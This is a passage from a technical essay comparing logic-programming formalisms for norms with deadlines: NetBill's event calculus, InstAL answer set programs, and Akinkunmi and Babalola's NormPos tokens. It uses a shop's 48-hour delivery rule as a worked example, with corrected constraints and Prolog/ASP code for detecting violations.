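Timeouts have the same defect, because `timeout(G)` identifies only the goods. If one consumer accepts a quote for the book at time 5 and another accepts one at time 12, the first consumer's timeout at time 15 also applies to the second consumer's debt and suspends the second consumer after three time units instead of ten.

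Artikis and Sergot acknowledge that a consumer could have several contracts pending at once, and say that each action and fluent should then carry a transaction number. They omit it for simplicity, calling it a "minor complication". Adding the numbers is easy if the programmer does so everywhere, including in the timeouts. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) instead separates repeated activations in its definitions. A norm can become active several times during a sequence of actions, and each activation produces an *instantiated norm* with its own deadline.

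### Deadlines inside the obligation

NetBill keeps the deadline outside the obligation, while *Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking* (King, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) includes it in the obligation fluent. The fluent `obl(aim, deadline)` requires the aim to occur before or at the same time as the deadline. For the book, this would be `obl(pay, timeout)`.

Two general rules then cover every obligation:

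- If the obligation holds and the aim occurs, the obligation is discharged.
- If the obligation holds, the deadline occurs and no discharge occurs in the same step, the obligation is violated.

A payment at exactly 15 is on time, because the discharge blocks the violation. The programmer doesn't have to write a new timeout rule for each kind of duty. By default, discharge and violation both end the obligation. King and colleagues point out that this is sometimes wrong, since someone who has committed a murder should still be forbidden to commit another.

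An agent violates a prohibition `pro(aim, deadline)` if the aim comes strictly before the deadline. King and colleagues show that `obl(a, d)` is equivalent to `pro(d, a)`. For example, an obligation to pay before the timeout is the same as a prohibition on the timeout arriving before the payment. The two fluents are discharged and violated in exactly the same circumstances, even though the consumer doesn't control the clock. A prohibition with the special deadline `never` is permanent.

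The aim can itself be an obligation. King and colleagues needed this to model the European Union's Data Retention Directive of 2006, which required member states to make communications providers store data about their customers' calls and messages. They write it as an obligation to impose an obligation:

```
obl(obl(storeData(isp, ada, metadata), now), now)
```

In the paper's test, a user called Ada uses electronic communications but has not consented to the storage of her data. The program treats the directive's requirement as unfair data processing and derives a violation of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014 because it did not comply with the Charter. If Ada has consented, the program no longer treats the requirement as unfair processing.

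### InstAL and its answer set programs

King and colleagues built their system on InstAL, the Institution Action Language, which a compiler translates into answer set programs. An InstAL description separates what people observe from what it means in the institution. Adapted to the purchase, it might contain:

```
exAccept(C, G) generates accept(C, G);
accept(C, G) initiates obl(pay(C, G), timeout(G));
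```

The first line turns an observed message into an acceptance, but only if the acceptance has institutional power at that moment. InstAL records this power with a `pow` fluent, much like NetBill's. The second line starts the obligation.

The compiled program also contains rules for persistence. Without the parts that identify the institution and the type of fluent, they are:

```
holdsat(F, J) :- holdsat(F, I), not terminated(F, I), next(I, J).
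holdsat(F, J) :- initiated(F, I), next(I, J).
```

A fluent holds in the next state if it holds in the current one and no event ends it, or if an event has just started it. These rules carry the fluent forward one state at a time, whereas in the event calculus, one gets the same result by finding the earlier event that started it.

The original InstAL forbids whatever isn't explicitly permitted. King and colleagues changed it to permit anything that isn't forbidden, because that is how the European laws in their case study work. They also added obligations about obligations, and fluents that hold only while another fluent does.

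Since the result is an answer set program, the solver can try every sequence of events up to a chosen length and return those that contain a violation, so the user doesn't have to supply a complete record of events. If it returns none, no sequence up to that length breaks the rules. A legislator or system designer could run this check before the rules take effect.

A 2009 scheme by Panagiotidi, Nieves and Vázquez-Salceda, also for answer set programming, attaches three conditions to each norm. As Akinkunmi and Babalola describe it, a norm becomes active when its *activating condition* becomes true and stays active until its *deactivating condition* becomes true. The *maintenance condition* represents the deadline, and the agent violates the norm if this condition becomes false while the norm is active. The shop's 48-hour rule would become active when payment is acknowledged and stay active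 until the customer has the order. Its maintenance condition would be that no more than 48 hours have passed. Each norm also specifies the agent, the kind of norm and the state of affairs the agent must bring about.

### Can an earlier act discharge a later duty?

Akinkunmi and Babalola object that an obligation with only a deadline has no earliest time for fulfilling it. Their example is a garage that must repair a car within four days of its arrival. If the garage repaired the same car last year, they argue, the program might count the old repair towards the new obligation. They raise this objection against King et al. and Panagiotidi et al., and say that a program can avoid the mistake only by deleting the record of each act once that act has discharged a duty.

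The objection does not apply to King and colleagues when the aim is an event. Their discharge rule checks the events of the current step and applies only if the obligation already holds. Last year's repair is not among today's events, so nobody has to delete it to stop it from discharging an obligation today. NetBill's payment rule also avoids the objection because it requires the obligation to hold at the time of the payment.

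The objection succeeds when the aim is a state. King and colleagues also count an obligation as discharged if its aim is a fluent that already holds. If a programmer writes the garage's aim as `repaired(car17)`, and that fluent has held since last year because nothing ended it, the new obligation is discharged as soon as it starts. Panagiotidi and colleagues' scheme seems more exposed to this problem, since Akinkunmi and Babalola say it detects violations from changes in conditions and not necessarily from actions. The behaviour is correct for some duties. For example, a driver who must be insured by Friday and already has insurance doesn't need another policy.

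Akinkunmi and Babalola's own remedy is to state when the act must happen relative to the situation that called for it, so that a rule can require a car to be repaired after it arrives. This works only if the programmer specifies the earliest time the act can count, and their tax rule doesn't. It requires the tax payment to end no later than 31 days after the start of the year. A payment from any previous year meets that condition, so someone who paid once would comply in every later year.

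### Do events have to be instantaneous?

Akinkunmi and Babalola also object that actions in the event calculus have no duration. They say it can represent when their robotic sweeper starts and stops sweeping, but not the action as a whole, unless sweeping is treated as something like snowing. An agent needs to distinguish the two because sweeping, unlike snowing, is something it can decide to do.

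They are right that each event occurs at a single point in time. However, the start and end of an action can switch a fluent on and off:

```
initiates(start_sweeping(A), sweeping(A) = true, T).
initiates(stop_sweeping(A), sweeping(A) = false, T).
```

The fluent then holds for as long as the sweeping lasts, and the `holdsFor` predicate in Artikis and Sergot's version gives the whole interval. Sweeping also remains distinct from snowing, because only the sweeping events include an agent. Fornara and Colombetti make this distinction explicit by treating actions as a type of event that agents bring about.

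The rule that Akinkunmi and Babalola offer as the event-calculus version of the sweeper norm makes the approach look worse than it is. It derives the obligation at every moment in the five minutes after the snow stops, even if the sweeper has already started. A version in the style of NetBill would start the obligation when the snow stops and end it when sweeping begins:

```
initiates(snow_stops, obl(A, start_sweeping) = true, T) :- sweeper(A).
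initiates(start_sweeping(A), obl(A, start_sweeping) = false, T).
```

A timeout five minutes after the snow stops would detect a sweeper that hadn't started. The rest of the objection is mostly about convenience. A norm such as "sweep for ten minutes without a break" takes more work to express in the event calculus because the programmer must derive the interval from its endpoints and then measure it. Akinkunmi and Babalola instead give every action an interval from the outset.

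### The cost of looking back

An agent that uses these rules while trading needs answers quickly, but the axioms make it search its history. To check whether the consumer owes 23 at time 15, the program looks for the acceptance. It must then check that the consumer had the power to accept at time 5. That depends on whether the quote was open at 5, so the program must also search the events before that. In the worst case, a simple search for a single fluent compares every event that might have started it with every later event that might have ended it, which is about half a million pairs for 1,000 events.

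Artikis and Sergot say that their implementation is faster than the others they tried, including the Causal Calculator, a tool for a rival language called C+. They give no timings in the NetBill paper, so readers can't judge from it how many transactions a server could handle. They suggest speeding up their program with existing techniques, such as the "cached" event calculus that Chittaro and Montanari published in 1996.

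The paper also argues that its program can handle agents that arrive unexpectedly, because it doesn't need a complete list of participants and goods before it starts. Most of the other tools it discusses do need one, and adding a participant or good means compiling the rules again, which can take a long time. In a market that anyone can join, avoiding this step could matter more than the speed of a single query.

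The same program can't plan or prove general properties of the rules, such as that no consumer is ever both obliged and forbidden to pay. Fornara and Colombetti chose a different tool, the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner, partly because it can also search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Artikis and Sergot consider that system inefficient because each state contains the whole history of the protocol. They wanted a single formalism that could follow events as they happen and verify the rules in advance, but in the NetBill paper they describe only first steps towards one.

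## Naming the rule, the situation and the time limit

In the NetBill program, an obligation to pay records the consumer, the goods and the price, but not which purchase created the debt or which rule imposed it. Akinkunmi and Babalola include this information in every obligation that a program derives. Their predicate `NormPos` has five parts. For order 2, it looks like this:

```
NormPos(shop, obl(supply(order2)), ack2,
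        and(ge(B,E), le(E,tdisp(E,48))), SHIP48)
```

- `shop` is the agent.
- `obl(supply(order2))` is the *normative fluent*, in this case an obligation to perform an act of the type "supply order 2". A prohibition has `pro` instead of `obl`, and a permission has a negation sign in front of `pro`.
- `ack2` is the situation that calls for the act, the acknowledgement of payment for order 2.
- `and(ge(B,E), le(E,tdisp(E,48)))` is the time constraint. The supply must not begin before the acknowledgement ends, and must finish within 48 hours of it.
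- `SHIP48` identifies the general rule behind the obligation.

Akinkunmi and Babalola call such a statement a *normative token*. They write a general norm as a logic-program rule. The rule's head is a token and its body describes the situation, so the program derives a separate token for each situation that fits the description.

### A name for the rule

Suppose the shop sells some of its goods through an online marketplace that also requires supply within 48 hours. In plain Prolog, the two norms might be:

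```
supply_by(O, D) :- acknowledged(O, T), D is T + 48.
supply_by(O, D) :- marketplace(O), acknowledged(O, T), D is T + 48.
```

If order 2 came through the marketplace, both rules derive `supply_by(order2, 68)`, and that statement doesn't identify which rule produced it. This matters if the marketplace charges a fee for late orders and the shop's own rule doesn't. The program can derive the head of a rule, but the rule itself has no name that other rules could use.

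Akinkunmi and Babalola add the rule's name to its head and call this *rule reification*. The two rules now derive two tokens, one ending in `SHIP48` and the other in, say, `MARKET48`. A rule about fees can then apply only to `MARKET48`, and separate facts can record when each norm came into force. This needs no change to Prolog, because the name is one more argument. However, Prolog doesn't check that names are unique, so a programmer who accidentally gives two norms the same name loses the distinction between them. A norm with two alternative conditions needs two rules, and these can usefully share a name.

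Rules had names in earlier systems too. In *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues (2005) labelled each rule so that other rules could annul it, replace it or make an exception to it. But a derived obligation in their system contains only the required act, the time at which the obligation holds and the date of the body of law used to derive it, not the rule's label. Akinkunmi and Babalola's addition is therefore new compared with this system.

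Logic programmers had another way to get a rule's name into the conclusions. Delgrande, Schaub and Tompits, in *A Framework for Compiling Preferences in Logic Programs*, split every rule in two. If rule 42 derives `p` from `q` unless `w` is true, the new version is:

```
ap(n42) :- q, not w.
p :- ap(n42).
```

The first line records that rule 42 applies, and the second derives the original conclusion. Delgrande and colleagues also add a statement `bl(n42)` for when the rule is blocked. They named the rules so that a program could rank them when they conflict, for example by preferring newer laws to older ones. For the shop, the name would have to include the order, as in `ap(ship48(order2))`, because a plain `ap(ship48)` would only show that the rule applied to some order. With that change, the method links rule and duty just as the identifier in `NormPos` does. It also leaves `supply_by(order2,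 68)` unchanged, so the rest of the program doesn't need rewriting.

A third approach finds the rule's name after the program has run. In *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023), every rule has a label, and an explanation is a graph that assigns each true statement the label of a rule that supports it. Arrows lead to the statement from the statements that the rule used. *Comparing Non-minimal Semantics for Disjunction in Answer Set Programming* (2025) uses the same kind of graph and rules out cycles, so a statement can't help support itself. If two rules support a statement, it has two explanations, so `supply_by(order2, 68)` would have one graph with the shop's rule and another with the marketplace's. This would help someone auditing the program, but the labels are outside the program, so a rule about late fees can't refer to them.

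### When a fact describes a situation completely

Each situation has a name and a time interval. The acknowledgement for order 2 starts and ends at hour 20. Akinkunmi and Babalola write `Holds(f, s)` if fact *f* partly describes situation *s*, and `Holds**(f, s)` if it describes the situation completely.

They took this distinction from Schubert's (2000) work on how sentences refer to events, *The Situations We Talk about*. Suppose John sings in the shower and wakes Mary. His singing woke her, and arguably so did the larger event of John singing and showering, which "John showers" partly describes. If a partial description were enough to identify a cause, we would wrongly conclude that John's showering woke Mary. Schubert therefore needed a relation that holds only when a sentence describes the whole event, not just part of it.

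Norms also need the stricter relation, to prevent duplicate duties. Suppose a customer phones the shop while it is acknowledging payment for order 2. The acknowledgement partly describes a larger situation that also includes the call. If the norm required only a partial description, the program would derive one token for the acknowledgement and another for the acknowledgement plus the call. The shop would then have two duties to supply the same order, and a late delivery would count as two breaches. If the norm requires a complete description, the program derives only one token.

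Akinkunmi and Babalola count a description of a situation as complete even if other facts hold there, as long as the description implies them. Their norm about teachers depends on this definition, because the norm requires a class to describe the situation completely but also looks up the venue and the teacher. A companion paper, *Towards A First Order Logic Representation of Complex Situations* (Akinkunmi, 2018), uses a stricter definition, under which no other fact may hold in the situation. With that definition, the program would never derive the teacher's duty, because the venue is a second fact. So a programmer who combines the two papers has to choose one of the definitions.

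Akinkunmi and Babalola also describe a situation as a complete state of the world. This conflicts with how they use the term, because no single fact could completely describe the world at hour 20. Schubert's situations contain only limited information, and the norms make sense only if Akinkunmi and Babalola's situations do too.

Two of the paper's axioms about situations cause more serious trouble. One is meant to ensure that an event and the situation it describes occupy the same time. But the formula for processes also implies the converse, and the one for events seems intended to do the same, so an event describes every situation that occupies the same time. Suppose Ann teaches one class from 10 to 11 and Ben teaches another at the same time. Ann's class would then partly describe Ben's situation. By the definition of a complete description, her class implies that she is the teacher, so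 she would also be a teacher in Ben's situation. Another axiom allows only one teacher in each class situation, so Ann and Ben would have to be the same person. A one-way implication would avoid this.

The other faulty axiom defines when a process, such as a semester, completely describes a situation. It requires only that some event completely describes the situation, even if the event isn't part of the process. The semester would therefore completely describe both the acknowledgement at hour 10 and the one at hour 20. Since a process has the same time as any situation it describes, the whole semester would have to take place at hour 10 and again at hour 20, which is a contradiction. The axiom needs a condition linking the event to the process.

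### Time limits relative to a situation

A time constraint compares a point in the act, which is always the first argument, with a point in the situation, which is always the second. `B` stands for the beginning and `E` for the end, so `ge(B,E)` means that the act begins at or after the end of the situation. There are five comparisons: `eq` (equal to), `lt` (less than), `le` (less than or equal to), `gt` (greater than) and `ge` (greater than or equal to). The function `tdisp` moves a point by a number of time units, so `tdisp(E,48)` is 48 units after the end. `and`, `or` and `not` combine comparisons.

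Akinkunmi and Babalola's example is the snow-sweeping robot. With `disp` corrected to `tdisp`, the token is:

```
NormPos(Robosweeper, obl(Sweep_Snow), Snowing,
        and(gt(B,E), le(B,tdisp(E,4))), Norm001)
```

Suppose it snows from 6:00 to 7:30 and one unit is a minute. The first comparison requires the robot to start sweeping after 7:30, and the second requires it to start by 7:34. Starting at 7:25, while it is still snowing, doesn't count. Neither does starting at exactly 7:30, though replacing `gt` with `ge` would allow that. The constraint doesn't restrict when the sweeping ends, so the robot could stop after ten seconds and still comply.

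In 1983, James Allen described thirteen ways in which two time intervals can be related, such as one coming before the other or overlapping it. Akinkunmi and Babalola's notation can express these relations and also distances in time. Norms with deadlines need both, because "before" puts two events in order without limiting the gap between them, and the shop's rule depends on whether that gap is more than 48 hours.

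### Tokens for the three orders

In Prolog, the capitals `B` and `E` would be variables instead of names for a beginning and an end. With small letters, the shop's norm becomes:

```
normpos(shop, obl(supply(O)), ack(O),
        and(ge(b, e), le(e, tdisp(e, 48))), ship48) :-
    acknowledged(O, _).

time_s(ack(O), T, T) :- acknowledged(O, T).
```

The underscore stands for a value that the rule doesn't use. The term `ack(O)` names the situation, and the second rule gives the same hour for its beginning and end. This version replaces the `Holds**` condition with a direct lookup of the acknowledgement.

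The program derives three tokens. They have the same agent, constraint and identifier, and differ only in the order and the situation. None contains a date. To find the dates for order 2, we apply the constraint to its acknowledgement at hour 20. The supply must begin at hour 20 or later and end by hour 20 + 48 = 68. The same calculation gives the other two windows:

| Order | Situation | Acknowledged at hour | Window for supply |
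|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ack(order1)` | 10 | 10 to 58 |
| 2 | `ack(order2)` | 20 | 20 to 68 |
| 3 | `ack(order3)` | 50 | 50 to 98 |

The window includes both ends, so a delivery at exactly hour 68 is on time. The shop can also supply the order at the moment it acknowledges the payment. This avoids the problem in the NetBill rules, where a payment made at the moment of acceptance came too early to end the debt. The program compares the times of the act and the situation directly, without checking whether an obligation already holds.

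"Supply within 48 hours" could mean that the supply must start or finish by the deadline, and the programmer must choose one in this notation. Suppose a van leaves with order 2 at hour 66 and arrives at hour 70. The delivery is late because the constraint applies the deadline to the end of the supply. With `le(b, tdisp(e, 48))`, which applies the deadline to the start, it would be on time.

Akinkunmi and Babalola provide rules that test whether a particular act satisfies a constraint. They print four versions of the rule for `lt`, depending on which points it compares. Each argument can be a beginning or an end, with or without a shift, so there are 16 combinations for each comparison and 80 for all five. A programmer can avoid writing these by first working out each point:

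```
point(b, Start, _, Start).
point(e, _, End, End).
point(tdisp(P, N), Start, End, T) :-
    point(P, Start, End, T0), T is T0 + N.
```

Each comparison then needs only one rule, which finds a point in the act and a point in the situation and compares the two numbers. The paper gives satisfaction rules for `and` and `or` but none for `not`.

A test of this kind can confirm that the supply of order 1 at hour 40 falls between 10 and 58. It doesn't help the shop to plan a delivery, because the shop needs to know the deadline before there is an act to test. This extra rule calculates the window:

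```
window(O, From, To) :-
    normpos(_, obl(supply(O)), S,
            and(ge(b, e), le(e, tdisp(e, N))), _),
    time_s(S, _, From),
    To is From + N.
```

It works only for constraints of exactly this form, and Akinkunmi and Babalola don't provide a general method.

### Mistakes in the printed norms

Several of the paper's formulas don't match the norms they are meant to express. The table corrects each one, and its second column keeps the paper's various spellings of `tdisp`.

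| Norm | Printed constraint | Result | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher must arrive on time or at most 10 minutes late | `and(le(E,tplus(B,10)), ge(E,B))` | Arriving early doesn't count | `and(le(E,tdisp(B,10)), ge(E,tdisp(B,-30)))` |
| A student must register within a month of the start of the semester | `and(and(ge(E,B), le(E,B,30)), ge(B,B))` | `le` has three arguments instead of two, so the program can't test it | `and(ge(B,B), le(E,tdisp(B,30)))` |
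| A candidate must not enter an exam after the first 30 minutes | `gt(E,tplus(30))` | The 30 minutes have no starting point | `and(gt(E,tdisp(B,30)), le(E,E))` |
| Staff must not release a confidential document | `or(and(lt(B,E), ge(B,B)), and(le(E,E), gt(E,B)))` | A release that starts before the confidential period and ends after it is allowed | Add `and(lt(B,B), gt(E,E))` as a third alternative |
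| The government must grant citizenship to a person born in the UK | `eq(E,B)` | The government must finish granting citizenship as the birth begins | `eq(B,E)` |
| A taxpayer must pay in the first 31 days of the year | `or(eq(E,B), le(E,disp(B,31)))` | A payment from an earlier year counts | `and(ge(B,B), le(E,tdisp(B,31)))` |

The teacher's constraint is hard to repair. Under the printed version, a teacher who arrives at 9:55 for a class at 10:00 hasn't complied. Removing the lower limit would let yesterday's arrival in the same room count. The correction in the table accepts arrivals up to 30 minutes early, but it still excludes a teacher who has been in the room since 8:00 for another class. The duty is to be present, so it would be better to treat attendance as an act with a duration. The constraint `and(le(B,tdisp(B,10)), gt(E,B))` then requires the teacher's attendance to begin by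 10:10 and end after 10:00, so a teacher who is in the room from 8:00 to 11:00 complies.

If we add only the missing `B` to the exam norm, the ban never ends. A candidate who sat an exam in a hall last week would break last week's ban by arriving there on time for another exam today. The tax rule instead lacks a lower limit, a fault Akinkunmi and Babalola themselves criticise in deadline-based schemes.

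Akinkunmi and Babalola may have confused the order of the arguments in the citizenship formula. They explain `eq(B,E)` as meaning that the first interval ends when the second begins, but by their own convention it means that the first begins when the second ends. If they also had the order reversed when they wrote `eq(E,B)` for citizenship, they meant the grant to begin when the birth ends, which makes more sense.

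The paper's translation of Allen's "overlaps" is also too broad. The formula `and(lt(B,B), lt(E,E))` only requires the first interval to begin before the second begins and end before the second ends. An act from hour 1 to hour 2 therefore counts as overlapping a situation from hour 5 to hour 6, although three hours separate them. Adding `gt(E,B)` fixes this by requiring the act to end after the situation begins.

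Other mistakes are outside the time constraints. The norm about confidential documents has `Prohibition` in its head instead of `NormPos`, so a program that searches for `NormPos` tokens would never find it. The registration norm applies only if the semester falls "within" someone's time as a student, and the paper's definition of "within" excludes equal intervals. An exchange student enrolled for exactly one semester would have no duty to register. Replacing `Within` with the paper's `Subinterval`, which includes equal intervals, fixes this.

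The same norm exempts suspended students, but it checks for the suspension in the situation that the semester completely describes. That situation includes only facts that the semester implies, and a semester doesn't normally imply that a particular student is suspended. The program would probably miss the suspension and require the suspended student to register. The norm should check for the suspension in a situation that the semester only partly describes.

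### Matching an act to its duty

A token names the situation that created the duty, but the act that fulfils the duty doesn't have to be linked to that situation. Any act of the right type counts if the right agent performs it at the right time. Time limits are therefore important, because without one a payment can count for the wrong year or an arrival for the wrong exam.

Even with correct time limits, one act can wrongly satisfy two obligations if their windows overlap. Suppose a driver must pay each parking ticket within 28 days and gets two £50 tickets, on day 1 and day 10. If the norm requires only an act of type `pay(50)`, a single payment on day 15 satisfies both tokens, much as one payment could end two debts in NetBill.

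The programmer can prevent this by including the situation in the act, as in `pay(ticket(S))`. The record of each payment must then also identify the ticket, as a transaction number would in NetBill.

When the act is specific enough, the lower time limit can be unnecessary or even harmful. If the shop trusts a customer and delivers order 2 at hour 15, before acknowledging the payment at hour 20, the delivery falls outside the window and the program would require the shop to supply the order again. Since `supply(order2)` can't refer to any other order, the programmer could safely remove `ge(B,E)`. The garage still needs the limit for `repair(car17)`, because it may repair the same car many times.

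### Duties that change while they are pending

Some difficulties come from the design of `NormPos` itself. A token's constraint limits when the act may happen, but the token has no time at which it starts or stops being in force. If the customer cancels order 2 at hour 30, the program still derives the duty to supply it, because the acknowledgement happened at hour 20.

Adding `not cancelled(O)` to the rule removes the token for the whole history, so the program can no longer derive that the shop owed the order at hour 25, as the event calculus can. A similar problem arises if the customer agrees at hour 60 to wait another day. The programmer could write a rule that gives a different token after an extension, but the program would then have no record of the original deadline unless the programmer stored it separately. Adding a sixth argument for the period in which the token is in force would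 help, but would also require rules for when that period ends.

Situations that are still going on cause another problem, because a constraint may refer to the end of a situation's interval. Under the weather rule, a driver clearly may not park at 2:30 if it is raining then. But a program that needs the end of the rain to test the constraint can't complete the test, because nobody yet knows when the rain will stop. Akinkunmi and Babalola describe their time points as belonging to an "anticipated" interval, which suits a class or an exam with a scheduled end. For rain, the program would need a provisional end, such as the current time, and would have to update it until the rain stopped.

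Conditions that something has not happened also take extra work to express. Schubert argues that "it has not rained for several weeks" describes a real situation, which can last and ruin crops. His logic therefore allows negative and more complex sentences to describe situations completely, while Akinkunmi and Babalola allow only simple facts to do so. To express "water the garden after a week without rain", a programmer would have to invent a fact such as `dry_week` and write separate rules for when it holds.

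### An untested design

Akinkunmi and Babalola report no implementation, no experiment and no analysis of their method's computing time. Trying to run the norms would probably have revealed many of the mistakes above, such as the comparison with three arguments.

Translating the axioms directly into a logic program would also make the program create situations without end. According to one axiom, if a fact partly describes a situation, there is another situation at the same time that the fact describes completely. The program would need to name this second situation. But a fact that completely describes a situation also partly describes it, so the axiom would apply again and the program would need to name a third, and so on. A programmer could prevent this by applying the axiom only when no complete description exists yet, or could avoid the axiom by naming the relevant situations directly,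 as the shop's program does with `ack(O)`.

For a norm like the shop's, the useful part of the design is therefore just an identifier for the rule, a name for the event that triggered it and a time constraint that other rules can inspect. The program derives one token per order without needing the general theory of situations.

Other norm languages are closer to practical use. Van Binsbergen reports that academic and industrial projects have used eFLINT, a language introduced in 2020, for norms such as privacy regulations and data processing agreements. Its interpreter can analyse past cases, or events as they happen, and report violations. Researchers later defined eFLINT formally by translating it into logic programs, which also resolved problems with how the language handled negative conditions.

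## Inferring that a norm has been broken

The tokens derived from the 48-hour rule specify what the shop must do for each order. A program also needs rules that compare each token with the record of events to determine whether the shop did it. Akinkunmi and Babalola give such rules. Each conclusion names an agent, a norm and a situation, such as "the shop violated `SHIP48` with respect to the acknowledgement of payment for order 2".

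### Three conditions for a violation

Under these rules, an agent violates a norm in a situation if three conditions hold:

1. The program derives a token that places the agent under an obligation or a prohibition because of that situation.
2. The agent fails to conform to the token.
3. The norm was valid with respect to the situation.

An agent fails to conform to an obligation if it never performs an act of the required type at a time that satisfies the constraint. It fails to conform to a prohibition if it performs an act of the forbidden type at such a time.

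The printed rules contain some slips. In the rule for broken obligations, the token calls the required type of act `act-type`, but the test for a matching act uses a different variable, `a-type`. If a programmer copied this into Prolog, the program would find a violation only if the shop did nothing at all in the 48 hours, so a shop that sent out a newsletter but never supplied the order would not be in violation. In the rule for broken prohibitions, the agent under the prohibition is `p` and the agent who acts is `a`. If a university forbids an employee to release a document and a journalist releases it, the program records a violation by the journalist. The rule also looks up the time of the agent instead of the time of the act. The program below uses corrected versions of both rules.

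### The three orders at hour 80

The rule for broken obligations requires that no act has the right type, actor and time. An ASP rule can't state this directly, because a solver rejects any rule with a variable that appears only after `not`. The programmer instead defines a helper predicate, `done`, which is true if a suitable act exists, and then writes `not done` in the rule.

With the facts about the three orders from earlier, the program is:

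```
enacted(ship48, 0).

normpos(shop, obl(supply(O)), ack(O), within(48), ship48) :-
    acknowledged(O, _).
time_s(ack(O), T, T) :- acknowledged(O, T).
act(shop, supply(O), T, T) :- supplied(O, T).

done(A, X, S, within(K)) :-
    normpos(A, _, S, within(K), _), time_s(S, _, End),
    act(A, X, From, To), From >= End, To <= End + K.

valid(N, S) :-
    enacted(N, T), time_s(S, Start, _), T <= Start,
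    not repealed_since(N, T, S).
repealed_since(N, T, S) :-
    enacted(N, T), time_s(S, _, End),
    repealed(N, R), T <= R, R <= End.

conform(A, N, S) :-
    normpos(A, obl(X), S, C, N), valid(N, S), done(A, X, S, C).
violate(A, N, S) :-
    normpos(A, obl(X), S, C, N), valid(N, S), not done(A, X, S, C).
```

The term `within(48)` abbreviates the time constraint in the shop's tokens. Prohibitions need two more rules, which swap `done` and `not done`:

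```
violate(A, N, S) :-
    normpos(A, pro(X), S, C, N), valid(N, S), done(A, X, S, C).
conform(A, N, S) :-
    normpos(A, pro(X), S, C, N), valid(N, S), not done(A, X, S, C).
```

The shop supplied order 1 at hour 40, inside its window of 10 to 58, so the program derives `conform(shop, ship48, ack(order1))`. It finds no supply of order 2 and derives `violate(shop, ship48, ack(order2))`, which is correct because the deadline was hour 68. It also derives `violate(shop, ship48, ack(order3))`, although the shop has until hour 98 to supply order 3.

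The published rules don't check the current time, so the fact `now(80)` doesn't affect the result. The program would have reported order 3 as a violation at hour 50, as soon as the shop acknowledged the payment. It would also have reported order 1 from hour 10 until its delivery at hour 40.

The rules work for an auditor who waits until every deadline has passed. But Akinkunmi and Babalola want a system to detect deviating behaviour from agents' past and present actions, and they want agents to learn from reports of their violations. They also write that an agent violates a low-level norm when its time interval expires, so the omission is probably an oversight. The correction takes one new rule and one more condition in the rule for broken obligations:

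```
expired(S, within(K)) :-
    normpos(_, _, S, within(K), _), time_s(S, _, End),
    now(T), T > End + K.

violate(A, N, S) :-
    normpos(A, obl(X), S, C, N), valid(N, S),
    not done(A, X, S, C), expired(S, C).
```

| Order | Window | Supplied | Published rule at hour 80 | Corrected rule at hour 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 58 | Hour 40 | Conforms | Conforms |
| 2 | 20 to 68 | No | Violation | Violation |
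| 3 | 50 to 98 | Not yet | Violation | No verdict |

The rule for conforming to a prohibition needs the same condition. Without it, a driver who hasn't parked in the first ten minutes of a rain shower would already count as having conformed, even though they could still park five minutes later.

### Judging without knowledge of the future

The corrected program can still give wrong answers about the past. Suppose the shop supplies order 3 at hour 95, and an auditor with the full log later sets the clock back to `now(80)` to check whether the shop had conformed by then. The program finds the later delivery and derives that it had. To prevent this, `done` must also require that the act finished by the time given in `now`.

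In *Verifying social expectations by model checking truncated paths*, Cranefield and Winikoff build this restriction into their definitions of fulfilment and violation. In their example, a customer who has placed an order is expected not to place another until the first has been paid for. The customer orders in state 1, pays in state 3 and orders again in state 4. Someone who can see the whole history knows in state 1 that the customer will meet the expectation. But Cranefield and Winikoff count it as fulfilled only in state 3, because before then the customer could still have placed a second order without paying.

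They cut off the history at the state being examined and evaluate the expectation in two ways. A formula is true on the *strong* reading only if the events so far prove it, and true on the *weak* reading unless those events refute it. An expectation is fulfilled if it is true on the strong reading and violated if it is false on the weak one. At hour 80, the events so far neither prove nor refute that order 3 is supplied by hour 98, so the expectation carries over to the next state. The `expired` condition has the same effect for the shop, but only for norms with a simple deadline.

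Some duties are already overdue when the program first derives them. *A Norm Enforcement Mechanism for a Time-Constrained Conditional Normative Framework* (Akinkunmi and Babalola, 2021) gives the example of a robotic car that should notify a garage at least 24 hours before it arrives for servicing. If the car arrives at hour 100, it should have sent the message by hour 76. But the arrival triggers the norm, so no token exists until hour 100. A car that has not sent the message is therefore in violation as soon as it arrives. That result is correct, but the token comes too late to help the car comply. To plan ahead, the car would have to apply the norm to its intended arrival.

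### Missing records and late reports

One recorded act is enough to establish that an agent broke a valid prohibition. The program infers that the shop failed to supply order 2 because there is no matching delivery anywhere in the log.

An incomplete log can therefore hide a broken prohibition or make a fulfilled obligation look broken. For example, the program fails to detect a parking violation if a warden forgets to record the car, and it wrongly infers that a shop broke an obligation if a clerk mislays the delivery note.

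The inferred violation is provisional, like any conclusion from negation as failure. If the clerk finds a note that dates the delivery to hour 60, the program no longer infers a violation. If the note gives hour 75, the violation stands because the delivery was late. New records can also overturn a finding that a prohibition was broken, though less often. For example, the clerk might find that the city repealed the parking ban before the rain started.

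*Specifying and Monitoring Obligations in Open Multiagent Systems using Semantic Web Technology* (Fornara, 2011) expresses obligations in OWL, a standard language for describing data on the web. OWL doesn't use negation as failure, so an OWL reasoner can't infer that an obligation is unfulfilled from the lack of a matching act. Fornara therefore added a separate program that periodically lists every obligation the reasoner can prove fulfilled. An obligation counts as violated if it is active, its deadline has passed and it isn't on the list.

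The list is reliable only if the log is complete, and Fornara assumes that it is. She also assumes that the program recording events can enter them only as they happen. This keeps late reports from overturning a verdict, but it means that nobody can correct the log after a sensor or a clerk misses a delivery.

Another solution is to wait until the log is likely to be complete. Suppose the carrier's reports can arrive up to 24 hours late. The programmer can replace `now(T)` in the `expired` rule with `complete_to(T)`, where T is always 24 hours behind the clock. At hour 80 the log is complete only up to hour 56, so the program gives no verdict on order 2. It reports the violation at hour 93, when the log is complete up to hour 69. Reports that are up to 24 hours late no longer cause false violations, but the customer waits a day longer for the shop to be held responsible.

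### Repeal before the deadline

Under Akinkunmi and Babalola's definition, a norm is valid with respect to a situation if someone enacted it no later than the situation began and nobody repealed it between then and the situation's end. They illustrate this with their citizenship norm, which they treat as enacted in 1950 and repealed in 1981. A birth in 1970 obliges the government to grant citizenship and a birth in 1985 doesn't. (Their example records the date with `Enact`, but the rule looks for `Enact-at`, so a program with both would never find the norm valid.)

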